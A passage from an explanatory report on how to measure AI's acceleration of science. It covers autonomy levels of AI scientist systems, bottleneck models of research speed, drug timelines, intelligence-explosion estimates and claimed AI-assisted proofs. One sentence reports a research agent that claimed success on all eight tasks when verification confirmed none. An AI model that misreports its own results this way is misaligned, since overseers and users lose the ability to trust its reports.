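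In another project, researchers asked Co-Scientist how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic-resistance genes spread between species of bacteria. They had already found the answer but not yet published it. In two days, Co-Scientist arrived at the same explanation and ranked it first. However, the researchers chose the question knowing that it had an answer, and much of the difficulty of choosing a research question is not knowing whether it can be answered.

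Co-Scientist belongs at King's level 2, and *AutoResearch AI* also places it at L2. It is less autonomous than a single run of The AI Scientist, but its best hypotheses have held up in laboratory tests, while The AI Scientist's best paper met the standard for a workshop.

CAMEO, a materials-research platform from 2020, is the only system that Ding and colleagues place in their validated group. It maps which crystal structures form in a material under different conditions. It uses Bayesian active learning, in which the uncertainty of a statistical model guides the choice of each measurement and the result updates the model. Measurements of the material therefore correct wrong predictions, whereas The AI Scientist depends on scores computed by its own software. CAMEO fits King's level 3, since people supplied the topic and the starting inputs. However, Ding and colleagues also report that people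 were involved in individual steps. If those people were making real choices about what to measure, level 2 would be fairer.

### How many claims can be checked?

Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems, most of them for machine-learning research, and assigned nine to L4. They found evidence of a loop driven by an internal score or an automated reviewer in seven of the nine, and of a loop steered by an outside check in only one, CAMEO, which does not use a language model. The developers of the remaining system, Claw AI Lab, say that it has a closed loop, but their released material does not show how results feed back.

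ChatBattery, which uses a language model to propose battery materials, came closest to qualifying among the systems that did not. A laboratory made its material only to confirm the final candidate, so the experiment could not redirect the search.

Outsiders would find it hard to check most of these systems in detail. Developers released code for 20 of the 24, but only nine systems came with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Only nine came with any account of how the developers checked that the results were new. The developers disclosed at least one point where people took part for 21 systems, and explained how they selected the results for 16. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the released code still runs.

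The counts of autonomy levels are less reliable than the counts of released files. When a second person independently coded ten of the systems, the two coders agreed on the level of autonomy for only half of them, compared with 90% agreement on what had been released. The second coder had read only the abstracts, which probably explains some of the difference. The sample also does not represent science in general well. Ding and colleagues added CAMEO by hand for contrast, and they discussed the robot scientist Adam without coding it, although it too revised its hypotheses after physical experiments.

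A system's own reports of success are a poor substitute for these checks. Ding and colleagues cite an experiment in which a research agent reported success on all eight of its tasks, but verification confirmed none of those successes.

### The case against "end-to-end" autonomy

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (May 2026), Bisht, Kumar and colleagues challenge developers who claim "end-to-end autonomous discovery", which they take to mean a complete cycle of research, including the choice of problem, without meaningful human involvement. They accept that agents built on language models are already useful collaborators. They exempt mathematics from their criticism because a proof-checking program can accept a result or return a detailed error within seconds. In the natural sciences, a single attempt to make a material can take months, and someone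 then has to interpret the result.

Their first objection is that people still choose the problems, and that AI pushes them towards problems that are easy to measure. They cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as other scientists, while AI adoption was associated with a 4.6% fall in the range of topics studied. Their second objection is that language models learn from published papers, which leave out most failed experiments and much of the practical knowledge of laboratory work. In a 2016 study, a model trained on unpublished failures chose better conditions for making certain crystals than experienced chemists did.

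The third objection concerns the later stage of training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that human raters prefer. Bisht and colleagues argue that this pulls hypotheses towards the consensus. To look for this effect, they gave 12 leading models from four companies about a hundred papers on materials science and biology, and asked each model for ten new hypotheses extending each paper. They measured how similar the hypotheses were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is identical. For materials science, the average similarity was 0.72 between answers from the same model and 0.64 between answers from different companies' models. Ten hypotheses from one model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models to only 3.6.

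This is good evidence that asking several models adds little variety. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the experiment did not compare models before and after preference training. The experiment also did not compare the models with scientists, and ten scientists who had just read the same paper might repeat one another too.

The last objection is that agents rarely learn from results. Most scientific benchmarks reward a single correct answer, and few agents can use a physical experiment to correct the model behind their predictions. Bisht and colleagues cite a study of more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs, and refuting evidence led them to revise a belief in only 26%.

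The best reply is that these are faults in how developers have built language-model agents so far, and other machines already lack some of them. Adam and CAMEO both adjusted their experiments in response to physical measurements. Neither could read the literature or move to a new field, but language models do both well. The remaining task is to combine the two kinds of system, which King regards as the central problem. A system with its own laboratory would also record its own failures, which would partly fill the gap in the published literature.

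*Closing the Empirical Loop* describes AI agents that developed three studies in cognitive science, analysed data from human participants and wrote the manuscripts. People launched and monitored the experiment and chose between versions of the final figures. The data came from outside the computer, but the work was much easier to automate than chemistry.

Bisht and colleagues argue that larger models and better surrounding software will not be enough, because the problems come from how developers train the models. This is only partly supported by one of their own sources, the study of 25,000 runs, in which the underlying model explained 41.4% of the variation in success and the surrounding software only 1.5%. That is a good reason to doubt that better software will fix the agents, but better models still might. Bisht and colleagues do not think autonomous AI scientists are impossible. Among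 other changes, they recommend training models on scientific simulations and giving agents a lasting record of what they believe and how strongly.

The objection about choosing problems is the strongest. People chose the field for all three systems described above, and none of them could have decided that a different field mattered more. Calling these systems "end-to-end" is therefore an overstatement if the term includes choosing the problem.

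### Nine discarded runs

How autonomous is research if a person runs a system ten times on the same question, discards the first nine runs because they failed, and publishes the tenth unedited?

The case is hard to classify because a person discarded results. A person also set the question, but King allows people to set the objective at level 3 and high-level goals at level 4. The case is L2 on the *AutoResearch AI* scale because a person decided which result to accept. It could reach the top level on the scale in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to using AI in mathematics and machine learning. At that level, the agent runs the experiments, but the researcher still verifies the results and decides which ones merit publication.

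Lu and colleagues defended their filtering of The AI Scientist's work. They say that without it, the system would still have produced the same papers in the same form, along with others and at a greater total cost. This is a fair answer to the charge that people wrote the papers, but it does not show that the system could have told which papers were worth submitting. A system that could not do this would need close supervision.

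Lu and colleagues' automated reviewer gives a rough idea of how much the person contributes. On papers from 2025, it accepted 83% of those that the conference had accepted, but also 52% of those that the conference had rejected. At the same rates, it would probably accept the one good paper from the ten runs along with four or five of the nine failures, and someone would still have to pick out the good one. Lu and colleagues report that the reviewer is about as accurate as human reviewers. This is true on average, but it accepts more bad papers and rejects fewer good ones than they do. In the comparison the paper uses, human reviewers accepted only 17% of the papers that they should have rejected, and missed about half of the good ones.

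The level also depends on how the nine runs failed. If they crashed, a simple automatic rule could have discarded them, so the person contributed almost nothing and the project is level 3 or 4, depending on how broad the question was. If they produced plausible papers with mistakes that only an expert would notice, the expert did an essential part of the research, and the project is level 2 even if people typed very little.

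In the worst case, the nine runs were sound and simply found no effect. Suppose the idea is false and each run has a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one of ten runs appears to succeed is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. By discarding the other nine, the person has made the result less trustworthy, and a reader who sees only the tenth run cannot know this.

A developer who reports this project should therefore give the number of runs and the rule for discarding them, as well as the level of autonomy within a run. Bisht and colleagues propose that AI systems register each hypothesis in a public repository before testing it, which would take a single automatic request. The nine failures would then stay on record. The developer could also test whether the person was necessary by having the system choose one of its ten runs and checking whether it picks the tenth.

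## What it means to speed up research

"Faster research" can refer to at least four quantities: how quickly a researcher completes a task, how much each researcher produces, how quickly a field advances, and how soon people can use the resulting technology. Any of the first three can improve without the next one improving.

### From faster tasks to usable technology

Suppose an AI agent cuts the time a biologist spends analysing an experiment from a week to an hour. The biologist will produce more only if the analysis was holding up the work. Blekhman argues in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that it usually isn't. AI can search the literature, analyse data and edit text, but most biomedical research is waiting for something else, such as a grant, which takes 12 to 18 months to get. Consistent with this, Yu found that structural biologists published no more papers after AlphaFold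 than before.

Even if each researcher produces more, the field may not advance faster. According to *How AI could slow scientific progress*, the number of published papers doubles every 12 years, and research spending by the top seven funders rose fourfold between 2000 and 2021, yet science has been slowing. The essay compares increasing production to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the jam. Papers are much easier to count than progress, so the slowdown is less certain than the growth in papers.

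AI could widen this gap because scientists who use it tend to publish more papers but on a narrower range of topics, as Bisht and colleagues noted. Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* reports that they also attract more citations and are promoted sooner, so the narrowing does not seem to hurt their careers. These are correlations, and ambitious scientists may have adopted AI earlier.

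A field can also advance for years before anyone can use what it has learned. Biologists gained millions of protein structures from AlphaFold, but Hill and Stein detected no change in early drug research three years later. Conversely, a technology can arrive sooner without any new science, for instance because a regulator reviews it faster.

### Choosing a baseline

The baseline for the acceleration factor can be a world with no AI, the same researchers with last year's tools, or a fixed period in the past.

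An acceleration factor depends on the baseline used. Suppose a field produced 10 useful results a year from 2020 to 2024 and produces 24 this year. It would have produced 16 this year with last year's AI and 12 with no AI. The acceleration factor is 2.4 relative to 2020–2024, 1.5 relative to last year's AI and 2 relative to no AI.

The no-AI baseline isolates what AI contributes, but nobody can observe it, and it becomes harder to estimate as researchers reorganise their work around AI. Last year's tools are a more practical baseline because an experimenter can give them to half of a group. However, this comparison does not show cumulative gains. If AI speeds up a field by 10% every year, the speed-up factor against last year's tools stays at 1.1, but after eight years the factor against no AI is 1.1⁸, or about 2.1.

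Using a fixed past period as the baseline lets anyone check the records, but it counts the effects of bigger budgets, more researchers and better instruments as effects of AI. The choice of baseline makes a threshold such as Anthropic's, which refers to a doubling of the pace of AI progress, easier or harder to reach.

### The bottleneck formula

Suppose a project takes one year, and AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times faster. The rest of the work still takes 1 − *s* of a year, and the accelerated part takes *s*/*k*. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the acceleration factor:

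1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

If *s* is 0.6 and *k* is 10, the project takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of a year, and the factor is about 2.2. Even if the AI were infinitely fast, the other 0.4 of a year would remain, so no value of *k* can raise the factor above 1/0.4, or 2.5.

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to calculate how much a faster component speeds up a whole computer. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies the law to science and lists work that more intelligence does not directly speed up, such as collecting samples from the ocean floor, building a ten-billion-dollar telescope and certifying that an aircraft is safe.

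| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI is 2 times faster | AI is 10 times faster | AI is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 100 |

Once AI is ten times faster than people at part of the work, extending it to more of the work usually helps more than making it even faster. However fast it is, an AI that covers 90% of a project can make the whole project at most 10 times faster, while one that covers 99% could make it up to 100 times faster.

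The formula also leaves out any new work that AI creates. If people in the 60% example must spend an extra tenth of a year checking the AI's output, the project takes 0.56 of a year and the factor falls from 2.2 to 1.8.

Suppose a drug needs four years of discovery and eight years of trials. AI that makes discovery ten times faster would cut the total from 12 years to 8.4, making the whole process about 1.4 times faster. Instant discovery would make it 1.5 times faster.

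### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a real drug with a similar history. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Insilico used AI both to identify an enzyme called TNIK as a target and to design a molecule that blocks it. The company's paper, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, reports that it took roughly 18 months to get from the target to a candidate drug. AJMC's *AI Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives 30 months from the start of the search for a target to the end of the first human tests.

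The later stages are taking much longer. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had dosed the first patient in the phase III trial, the large trial that usually precedes approval. The remaining dates in the table are the company's plans, as reported in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026).

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Insilico identifies the target | End of 2019 |
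| Insilico chooses a candidate drug | About 18 months later |
| First phase III patient receives a dose | September 2026 |
| Last phase III patient enrols | November 2028 (planned) |
| First phase III results | December 2029 (planned) |
| Approval | September 2030 (planned) |

If everything goes to plan, rentosertib will take almost 11 years from target to approval. In its July announcement of the trial, Insilico Medicine (2026) said that early discovery traditionally takes 2.5 to 4 years, which implies that AI saved 1 to 2.5 years. The acceleration factor for the whole schedule is only about 1.1 to 1.2, and even instant discovery would have raised it to no more than 1.4. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that after the discovery stage, drug development moves at the same pace as everyone else's.

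The schedule also depends on the drug working. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, the volume of air that patients could forcibly exhale rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest single daily dose and fell by 20 in the placebo group. The result is encouraging, but the two groups had only 18 and 17 patients. The phase III trial will treat 320 patients over 52 weeks and could still fail.

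Developing each drug faster is different from developing more drugs. A company that discovers candidates faster can start more of them, and Insilico says it has nominated 31. Several years later, more new drugs could reach patients each year, even if each one took as long as before. But the additional trials would need funding and patients.

### Jones's model of research

The bottleneck formula treats the way a laboratory divides its money among tasks as fixed. Benjamin F. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, lets it change. He models a research project as a large set of tasks, all of which people can do and some of which machines, including AI, can also do. A laboratory with a fixed budget uses a machine for any task where it produces the same output for less money than a person, and divides its budget among the tasks to make as much progress as possible.

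The result depends on three quantities: the share of tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how much the slow tasks hold back the whole. Jones represents the last by the type of average used to combine the tasks. Excellent work on one task makes up for poor work on another in an ordinary average, but the weakest tasks count most in a harmonic average. The ordinary average of 1 and infinity is infinity, while the harmonic average is only 2.

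Jones mostly uses the harmonic average, and assumes that a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. If machines became infinitely productive at every task they already do, progress would then speed up by a factor of 2.25. The bottleneck formula gives only 1.5 for a share of one third. Jones's factor is higher because the laboratory no longer has to pay for the machine tasks and can spend 1.5 times as much on the human ones, and 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25. The factor falls to 1.44 if AI can do only half of the non-labour tasks and the rest still need equipment such as telescopes and particle accelerators.

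Larger gains require AI to take over work that people do now. If AI is infinitely productive and people keep a share *h* of their present tasks, the upper limit on the acceleration factor is

1 / (⅔*h*)²

If AI takes over a quarter of the tasks that people do today (*h* = 0.75), it can speed up research at most fourfold. If it takes over 90%, the limit is 225-fold. However intelligent it is, AI cannot speed up research tenfold until it does about half of these tasks. If it does 80% of them, a tenfold rise in machine productivity is roughly enough for a tenfold speed-up.

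Full automation does not guarantee a large speed-up either. Suppose machines do half of all research tasks now and then take over the rest, with the same average advantage over people as today. The speed-up factor is again 2.25. If machines had no cost advantage, automating everything would bring no gain for a given budget. In this model, PASTA could arrive without the explosion in progress that Karnofsky predicted.

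The harmonic average is the model's most important assumption, and the evidence for it is indirect. Jones relies on a 2019 study in which he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated the strength of bottlenecks in hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a median close to the harmonic average. That study compared only combinations of people, so its estimates may not apply to people working with machines, where the bottleneck could be a slow instrument rather than a weak co-author.

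In an April 2026 talk, *AI in Research & Development*, Jones (2026) also pointed out that statistical software does in seconds a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics does not seem to advance ten times faster as a result. He acknowledged that this is hard to measure. The comparison is most convincing for narrow tools. An agent that could also find the data, choose the method and look for mistakes would automate many more tasks, which is the change that matters most in his model.

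Jones expects the effect to vary by field. Very capable AI could multiply progress enormously in fields where almost all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics or software design, but the gain could be modest where experiments are a large share of the work, as in drug development or particle physics. He also expects the first burst of progress to fade in many fields because new ideas become harder to find. Even a small acceleration would matter if it lasted. If productivity growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's.

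### Forethought's case for large gains

Jones's bottlenecks might be weak in AI research, since most experiments run on computers. The research organisation Forethought has made the most detailed case for a large speed-up in this field. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) imagine that an AI company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The company can then do 900 times as much thinking but has the same computing power for experiments.

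Davidson and Houlden estimate that software progress would initially be 2 to 32 times faster than in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. By software they mean every source of AI progress other than more computing power, such as better algorithms and training data. They compared several rough methods:

| Method | Estimated speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|
| Ask five AI researchers for the total gain | 10 |
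| Ask the same researchers about each source of gain separately | 28 |
| Ask researchers how much less computing power would slow them down, and work backwards | 21 |
| Add up specific gains, such as smaller experiments and less waste | 5 for a superhuman coder, 417 for a superhuman researcher |
| Use a simple economic model | 15 |

In the economic model, the pace of progress depends equally on thinking and on computing power. Making each researcher 30 times faster multiplies that pace by the square root of 30, or about 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by only about 2.8, because people working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts. Doing both multiplies it by about 15.

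Davidson and Houlden then chose a median below most of the estimates, partly because weaker AI systems would have made the easiest improvements before full automation arrived. The median of 8 is therefore a judgement informed by the methods, not a result calculated by any of them. The methods are also less independent than they appear in the table, since several depend on the guesses of a few researchers, and two come from the same forecasting project, AI 2027. Davidson and Houlden describe their work as a "back-of-the-envelope calculation".

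The main disagreement with Jones is whether extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power. In the economic model that gave 15, it can, with diminishing returns but no limit. The bottleneck formula allows no such substitution. If thinking is half of the work and becomes 900 times faster, the formula gives a factor of just under 2, the bottom of Forethought's range. The same starting figures can therefore give a factor of 2 or 15, depending on an assumption that nobody has tested near this scale.

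If software progress became 8 times faster, AI progress as a whole would speed up by less. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to growth in computing power. If computing power kept growing at its old rate, overall progress would be about 4.5 times faster.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) separates the initial speed-up from automating AI research from the question of whether progress would then keep getting faster. It would if software improved twofold more than once each time total research effort doubled, because better AI would then produce each improvement sooner than the last.

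Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of this number is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They started from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, raised it to about 4 to allow for gains in capability and better use of trained models, and then lowered it, mainly because computing power would be fixed and improvements would become harder to find. These adjustments are much larger than the distance between 1.2 and 1, so the evidence barely favours continued acceleration over a slowdown. Their simulations give about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years would. They assume that nobody pauses the work to understand it, make it safe or assess legal risks.

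### Are the bottlenecks fixed?

The bottleneck formula assumes that the amount of slow work is fixed, but AI might reduce it. In the example with a factor of 2.2, the slow work took 0.4 of a year. If better planning halved that, the project would take 0.2 + 0.06 = 0.26 of a year, and the factor would be 3.8. This is more than the 2.5 that infinitely fast AI could achieve without reducing the slow work.

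One way to speed up research is to replace experiments with simulation or prediction, as AlphaFold did for many protein structures. But a prediction can replace an experiment only where people have good reason to trust it, and AlphaFold is less accurate for proteins with few known relatives. Drug trials are harder to replace because much of their purpose is to find effects that nobody predicted.

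Choosing better experiments could reduce the slow work in any field. If a laboratory usually makes 100 attempts to find a useful material and AI reduces this to 20, the search is five times faster even though each attempt takes as long as before. AI can also add to the slow work by suggesting more candidates to test. In his talk, Jones described GNoME, a Google DeepMind tool that suggested about ten times as many stable materials as researchers had known, and warned that finding a promising direction is often the beginning of a project. Someone still has to make the materials and find out whether they are useful.

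In medicine, choosing better drug candidates might matter more than discovering them faster. Suppose one in ten drugs that enter trials wins approval. If AI raised that to two in ten, the same number of trials would yield twice as many approved drugs, even if each trial took as long as before.

Laboratories can also run experiments in parallel. Insilico plans to spend 26 months enrolling patients at about 50 sites. If it could halve that time by opening more sites, rentosertib would arrive 13 months earlier, which equals the low estimate of the time AI saved in discovery. This would take money and enough willing patients, not greater intelligence. The last patient would still have to take the drug for 52 weeks, however, and laboratories cannot run experiments in parallel when each depends on the result of the one before.

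Computing power is a more flexible limit than physical time. Davidson and Houlden's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) estimates that, about every six months, better software halves the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. The same machines can therefore run more experiments of a given kind each year. This may not help with the most informative experiments if they have to be as large as the newest models. Davidson and Houlden reply that the number of such experiments researchers could run has never grown, because the largest models have grown along with the available computing power, and software has improved anyway.

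Training a new model can take months, which would also slow a rapid cycle of improvement. Developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training instead of making models more capable. When Davidson and Houlden added this to their simulations, the chance of making three years of progress in one changed by only about a percentage point.

Regulatory requirements can change faster than biology because people set them. According to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*, Insilico is taking rentosertib directly to phase III in China, skipping the intermediate phase IIb trial. This saves time but leaves less evidence for planning phase III. Regulators might allow shorter trials if AI could reliably predict how a drug would affect patients. Developers would first need to demonstrate that reliability by comparing the AI's predictions with the results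 of many full-length trials.

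## Thresholds defined by a discovery

Forecasters can define a threshold by naming a discovery or a standard of importance, which AI crosses when it makes a discovery that qualifies. Unlike an acceleration factor, this kind of threshold does not require an estimate of how fast research would have moved without AI. It also does not require access to the system's internals or help from its developer, because other scientists can check a published result even if the model behind it stays secret.

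Most proposed thresholds of this kind also require the AI to have done the work largely by itself. Forecasters can't determine this from the finished proof or drug alone. They also need to know about the process, including who chose the question, who had the main idea and how many attempts failed.

### Three proposals

Hiroaki Kitano, a biologist and chief executive at Sony AI, proposed the Nobel Turing Challenge in 2016. It calls for an AI system that can make a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2050. According to Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?*, the system must do the research "fully or highly autonomously". The computer scientist Yolanda Gil takes this to mean that the system decides which questions to answer, which experiments to run and which data to analyse.

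Only living people and organisations are eligible for a Nobel Prize, so the AI does not have to receive one, and someone other than the Nobel committees must judge whether its discovery is worthy. Bengt Nordén, a former chair of the Nobel Committee for Chemistry, looks for discoveries that are useful, have a large impact and open the way to further understanding. These qualities take time to show. AlphaFold's developers waited four years for their prize, a short wait by Nobel standards, and they won it for building the AI rather than for anything AlphaFold discovered on its own.

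In October 2025 researchers disagreed widely about when AI would succeed. King, who helps to organise the challenge, thought AI would almost certainly become good enough but was unsure whether it would take 10 years or 50. Sam Rodriques, who runs the research lab FutureHouse, expected a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2030 at the latest. Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI was more cautious. His team had tested 57 AI agents, which completed specific scientific tasks about 70% of the time but whole research projects only 1% of the time. Agents have improved a good deal since then, but the gap shows why the challenge requires AI to carry out the whole research process.

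The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, set a nearer target in 2025, when it predicted that AI agents would make a meaningful scientific discovery from hypothesis through experiment to paper. State of AI's *Can AI Agents Make Scientific Discoveries?* gives the criteria. The AI has to drive every stage, including the analysis and the writing. People may choose the broad field and provide physical access to a laboratory, but they "cannot quietly supply the central idea". The best evidence would be independent reproduction, validation by experts, or acceptance by a serious scientific venue with the AI's role disclosed. Acceptance at a workshop is not enough, which excludes the paper by The AI Scientist.

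State of AI grades its own predictions. It marked a 2023 prediction about self-improving agents as a miss, and a 2024 prediction that a major conference or workshop would accept an AI-generated paper as a hit. It planned to grade the discovery prediction in its October 2026 report. Before that report, it judged that no system had yet managed the whole process. AlphaEvolve had come close by finding a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires. But people had chosen the problem, written the scoring program and decided that the result mattered.

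Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a test for AGI that uses a discovery people have already made. Developers would train an AI only on what physicists knew in 1911, then see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. The date is well chosen because the AI would have most of the clues but not the central idea, that gravity is the curvature of space and time. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, and Einstein had predicted in 1911 that the Sun would bend starlight, but by only half the amount that the finished theory gives.

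Physicists could grade the answer without waiting years to learn whether it was important. Passing the test would also require a new concept, which is harder to demonstrate with a better algorithm or a new drug candidate. Running the test fairly would be difficult, though. A single later textbook in the training data could reveal the answer, as could a question that mentions curved space. People had also written far less by 1911 than developers now use to train a language model, so an AI might fail for lack of text rather than lack of ability. No existing general-purpose model can take the test, because all of them were trained on text about Einstein.

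### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose behaviour reflects the distribution of the prime numbers. The hypothesis is that all the points where the function equals zero, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. If it is true, the number of primes up to a given size never strays far from its expected value.

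Alpöge had a large part in the work. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began the search in a simpler area of mathematics, then steered it towards one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The work took months of repeated exchanges, according to a Quanta Magazine report summarised in Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026).

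Alpöge released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a proof assistant that dates from 2013, with no paper to explain the argument. He said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Mathematicians writing an ordinary paper skip steps that other experts can fill in, but Lean requires them to write out every definition and step in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) describes how this reduces the need for mathematicians to check their work repeatedly by hand.

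The kernel can still accept a proof of the wrong statement. Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had listed four questions to ask about any AI-generated proof in Lean, which Torres matches to the checks that followed:

1. **Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean?** Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so nobody had to rely on a version written for this proof.
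2. **Does the code compile?** Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files did.
3. **Does it prove that statement?** Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem matches the one in Mathlib. Rubinstein also found that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.
4. **Does it exploit a fault in the kernel?** A second kernel, which other programmers wrote independently, checked the 1,484,729 items that the main theorems depend on and found no errors.

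The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 21 November. The checks by Rubinstein and by Andrew Sutherland of MIT also cover a generalisation about primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13.

Four days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original. It passed checks by six kernels. There is still no complete proof that a person could read. Rubinstein has used Claude and two other AI systems to write a 265-page working guide, but the guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other statements without fully proving any of them.

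### Which thresholds does the proof meet?

The proof is important enough for any of these thresholds, but it doesn't meet their other conditions. In one question in the table, the forecasting site Metaculus (2024) asked when an AI "operating independently" would settle a Millennium Prize Problem and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, in 2000 and offered $1 million for each.

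| Threshold | Conditions the proof meets | Conditions it does not meet |
|---|---|---|
| Nobel Turing Challenge | Importance on a par with the best human research | High autonomy; a subject in which there is a Nobel Prize |
| State of AI prediction | Independent validation | An AI that drives every stage; a paper |
| 1911 test | None, since it is a different experiment | Training only on old knowledge; deriving general relativity |
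| Metaculus question | A solution to a Millennium Prize Problem | An AI operating independently; publication in a journal |

If Claude had worked alone, the proof would have come much closer to meeting three of the four thresholds. The result would have been identical, so these thresholds depend on information that the result does not contain.

### Whose discovery is it?

Credit for the Riemann proof is difficult to divide because both Alpöge and Claude may have been necessary. If neither would have found the proof without the other, a test of whether the discovery depended on the AI would correctly give Claude full credit. The same test applied to Alpöge would also correctly give full credit, so the results cannot be used to work out each contributor's share.

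An earlier result looks simpler. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated solution to another Millennium Prize Problem, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down in finite time, answering a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the company spent millions of dollars running up to 10,000 AI agents at once. The agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and translating it into Lean took another 17. Even so, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits AI in its headline and "mathematicians at OpenAI" in the summary below it.

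The project's history makes credit still harder to assign. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on closely related problems for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. They had built on an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had explored for several years. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it began after hearing rumours on 1 September that two Millennium Prize Problems had been solved. Buckmaster says that information about the pair's work had reached the company before it sent its first prompt. He asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on their Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts, and says he got no answer.

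Buckmaster said he was not making an accusation. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. But according to The Pioneer, OpenAI could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

The theorem can be known to be true without settling this dispute, but the dispute matters for a threshold that requires an autonomous discovery, because an AI that had absorbed the pair's approach in training would have done less of the work itself. The rumours may also have helped, since knowing that someone has solved a problem removes one of the main reasons to give up on it. OpenAI did not use them to choose the problem, though, because it tried all six that remained. A judge would need access to the training data to grade the result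 as an autonomous discovery, and a threshold based on results was supposed to make that kind of inside information unnecessary.

### One peak or a steady rate

A single discovery is weak evidence of how often a system can make others. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of solving any given famous problem and its developer tries it on 100 of them. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The developer would announce that success even though the system fails on such problems 99% of the time.

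OpenAI's project is a little like this. The company set its model on six Millennium Prize Problems and a few others, and one of its researchers said they had not expected it to solve any. Solving one of six problems this hard is astonishing, but it gives little indication of how the same system would do on the ordinary questions most mathematicians work on.

In October OpenAI released 377 further mathematical results, most from a single prompt each, according to the Quanta Magazine report in Torres. These are better evidence than the Riemann proof of how much mathematics AI can produce without an expert's guidance. But the number of results is a weak measure, because they vary in importance and, by Buzzard's account in mid-November, many had not yet gone through the last two of his four checks.

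A threshold based on one discovery also gives little warning. In August 2026 Claude was asked to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. It could not, but it produced a new result about the zeta function, which Anthropic called an "unintended byproduct". Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. This was a reasonable reading of the evidence, but Alpöge announced the proof three months later.

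Forecasters waiting for a Nobel-worthy discovery could also make the opposite mistake and miss an AI that greatly speeds up research. An AI that made thousands of modest improvements in chemistry and engineering, none of them worthy of a prize, could speed up research far more than one that proved a great theorem every ten years.

### Fields where a machine can check the answer

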